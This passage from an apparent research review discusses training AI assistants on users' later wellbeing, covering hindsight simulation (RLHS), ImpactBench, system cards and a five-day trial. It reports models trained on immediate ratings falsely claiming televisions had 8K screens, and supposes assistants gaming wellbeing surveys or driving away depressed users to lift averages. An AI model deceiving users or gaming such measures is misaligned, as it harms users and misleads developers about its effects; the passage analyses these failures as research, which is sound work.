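Suppose the value model first predicts that the user will score 52 out of 100 on the WHO-5 in a month. A comforting reply raises the prediction to 53, a blunt question lowers it to 51, and a plan to ask the other person directly raises it to 57. The rewards for these replies are +1, −2 and +6. If the user then scores 55, the algorithm adds a correction of −2. The rewards and correction add up to 3, which is the actual score minus the first prediction. The predictions in between cancel out, so they spread the credit over the replies without changing which conversations get the highest total reward.

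That guarantee depends on the final correction. A developer who trained on the predictions alone would teach the assistant to hold conversations that the value model scores highly, whether or not they help users. The predictions can also become less accurate as training changes the assistant's behavior. For example, the people who mention sleeping badly in the value model's data may mostly be those who feel bad enough to bring it up. If the assistant starts asking everyone about sleep, people with milder problems will write the same words, the value model's predictions for them will be too low, and the assistant will lose reward for asking a sensible question.

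The most demanding option is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes, preferring those that led to less regret or greater clarity. The developer doesn't have to judge each reply but must wait for the outcomes. The result of any single comparison also depends mostly on chance, whereas raters who compare two replies are responding to the replies themselves. If one kind of conversation leaves people 0.05 standard deviations better off than another, a person who had the better kind will outscore a person who had the worse kind only about 51% of the time.

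Anderson and colleagues propose combining these signals with separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's agency, and setting explicit limits on failures such as manipulation. They report no experiments with the signals, targets or limits.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Researchers at Princeton have tested a way to avoid the wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a user who rates advice at the end of a conversation is rating a prediction of how it will turn out. The assistant can influence that prediction, so training rewards it for raising the user's hopes. They distinguish two quantities:

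foresight value = the benefit the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation

hindsight value = the benefit expected by a separate model of the world, which the assistant's words do not influence

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a choice. A language model then simulates the result, and the simulated user rates the conversation after seeing it. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating a product's merits, because its claims don't affect the simulated result.

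The main experiments used an artificial shop. The assistant could see a table of three products and their features. The user couldn't see the table and had a requirement, such as an 8K television screen. The researchers scored the user's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained small Llama models on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell. In one example, the model claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when none did.

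They then tested two of the trained models with 200 people. Participants decided whether to buy a product and then rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Afterward, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product, which counted as regret.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
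| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

This is unusually clean evidence for the first premise. A developer who saw only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Some of the honesty also carried over to other subjects. On a test of made-up statements, the hindsight model scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

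The method is much harder to apply to personal advice. The simulator can look up in the table whether a television has an 8K screen, but to rate advice about cutting off a sister, it would have to predict years of family events. It would also have to account for what the assistant said, because the conversation may change how the user feels about her sister, and those feelings are part of the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex chains of consequences will need other forms of simulation.

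Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for people who fill in questionnaires. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with Lithuanian employees who had answered a workplace psychology survey. The models got the direction of most relationships between variables right, but their answers were too consistent and varied too little. A statistical formula without a language model reproduced the spread and correlations of human answers better than any of the 37 models. Users simulated this way would probably underrepresent the few people who react badly to a reply that most people like.

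### How optimizing the measure could fail

The fourth premise is that a higher score means a better life. An assistant trained on scores could break that link by changing how users answer. For example, it might learn to ask users what went well that week shortly before a survey is due. It might do this to only some users, since simulations by Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat a small, suggestible group differently. Sending surveys at random times from a separate system would help.

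The assistant could also lose the people who most need it. Suppose 90 users would score 70 for wellbeing and ten severely depressed users would score 30. The average is 66. If the assistant is curt with the ten and they leave, the average rises to 70 although nobody is better off. Health services with recovery targets face a similar temptation. The developer can reduce this risk by counting everyone who started and comparing each person with others who began at the same level, but people who leave rarely answer surveys.

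Training on outcomes also requires a company to link intimate conversations to facts about the person's life weeks later. The measures that are hardest for an assistant to influence, such as sleep records or income, are among the most intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept the privacy concern and ask for signals that are voluntary, minimal and designed to protect privacy. That seems right, but an assistant trained on volunteers would learn what helps them, which may not help other users.

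Finally, a single score applies one view of the good life to everybody, and that view depends on who chooses the score's components. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which starts from six areas of life in a Harvard measure, including health, relationships and finances. The technology company Gloo, which directed the research, added a seventh, faith and spirituality, drawing on work by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. The Harvard researcher behind the original measure, however, regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing but not as one of its main components.

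The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score in any area more than an ordinary average does. A model with 80 in six areas and 20 in faith would get about 66 instead of 71. Many religious users would approve of that penalty, but training on the score would also push the assistant to bring up spirituality with people who don't want it. Letting users choose their own goals would reduce this problem, but scores for different goals are hard to combine into one reward.

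### Using outcomes only for evaluation

A developer could avoid most of these failures by measuring users' wellbeing without training on the results. It would run trials of candidate versions, decline to release any that left people worse off, and keep questionnaire scores out of the reward.

This puts much less pressure on the measure, but still some. If a developer tested 20 equally good versions on 6,300 people each, the best would look about 0.02 standard deviations better than average by luck. Testing the winner again on new people would show that its lead was due to chance.

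Anderson and colleagues object to leaving training as it is because assistants already learn from proxies such as engagement, which affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They add that if the underlying model's responses are still geared toward winning approval, instructions and interface features will have to keep counteracting that tendency. Both are fair criticisms of present training, but they don't show that a noisy wellbeing score would make a better reward. Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them.

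Outcomes can also influence training indirectly. If a trial found that suggesting a particular friend to call helped lonely users, the developer could add this to the criteria raters use to judge replies. A person would then decide what the result meant and when it applied, much as a therapist does after an alert. This is slower than learning directly from outcomes, as the walking apps do, but safer for conversations about someone's marriage.

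### Current benchmarks and system cards

Most current tests score what the assistant writes. The broadest, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), draws on 26 benchmarks and has 809 criteria, each for a helpful or harmful behavior. For each criterion, simulated teenagers and adults hold six-turn conversations with a model, and another language model judges whether the behavior occurred.

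Ten models from 2026 showed the helpful behavior in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. The models differed much more in how often they avoided the harmful behavior than in how often they showed the helpful one, with avoidance ranging from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. They almost always invited the user to continue the conversation, avoiding this only 1.7% of the time.

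In one conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but stagnant job against an offer in another city. The model began with questions about money and career prospects. When the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged it, the model wrote that it had been too certain. A test of only its first or last reply would have missed this lapse.

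Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to review a sample of conversations. The automated judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, but the experts considered the examples an adequate test of the criterion in only 20 of 33 assessments. Every model failed every time on harmful planning-related behaviors, which the researchers think may reflect a scoring fault. They acknowledge that they measure behavioral proxies rather than effects on people. They nevertheless suggest that developers could use failures in training, which would make the criteria a large set of the easily obtained signals that Anderson and colleagues describe.

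Automated judges can be too generous to provide a useful training signal. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini gave mental-health replies an average safety score of 4.97, compared with 4.72 from human raters, and its scores varied less than half as much. When nearly every reply gets full marks, the scores do little to distinguish safer replies from less safe ones.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which measure whether replies comply with the company's own policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested for users under 18, including emotional reliance. OpenAI had trained Astra on safety for under-18s, including not presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. The improvement therefore suggests that the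 training changed the replies, but it doesn't show whether teenagers are less dependent as a result.

### A five-day trial of personalized advice

Longitudinal trials come closer to measuring effects on people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had participants talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. It randomly assigned them to a model that remembered earlier sessions, a model that had a summary of a survey they had filled in, or a model with no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished.

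Personalization did not significantly change most results, including how close people felt to the model, how much they regretted sharing information, and how confident they were in their own abilities. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session and found it more useful.

After five days, people who had used the memory model or the impersonal model were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Those who had used the survey-based model showed no such decline for friends and experts. The decline is concerning, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that chatbot use caused it.

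Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.05 would have been too small for them to detect. The trial is still a useful model for developers because it shows that people will come back daily (about 90% of those who started finished) and that researchers can measure effects outside the conversation, such as willingness to ask a friend.

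### Which measures predict later outcomes

*From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, calls for evaluation over longer periods with clinically meaningful criteria. The existing tests have a long way to go:

| Measure | What researchers compared it with | Later effects on users |
|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | Experts' verdicts on sampled conversations | None reported |
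| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Correct answers and language-model judges | None reported |
| OpenAI's emotional-reliance tests | OpenAI's policies | None reported |
| Hindsight ratings in RLHS | Whether the product met the requirement | Yes, within a shopping task |

Two narrower tests have the same gap. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) checks automated judgments about psychosis against a consensus of human raters, using criteria developed with clinicians. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) presents a benchmark for American teenagers in which the automated judge matched experts on 77% of 30 items. According to the paper, this score does not estimate clinical outcomes.

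Agreement with experts is useful because experts know which replies are dangerous. But experts can agree about a reply and still be wrong about its long-term effects on people, just as the many supporters of psychological debriefing were wrong about its effects.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some idea of what validation might find. Its relationship-seeking models increased attachment but made no difference to emotional health, and ImpactBench counts similar behavior as a failure.
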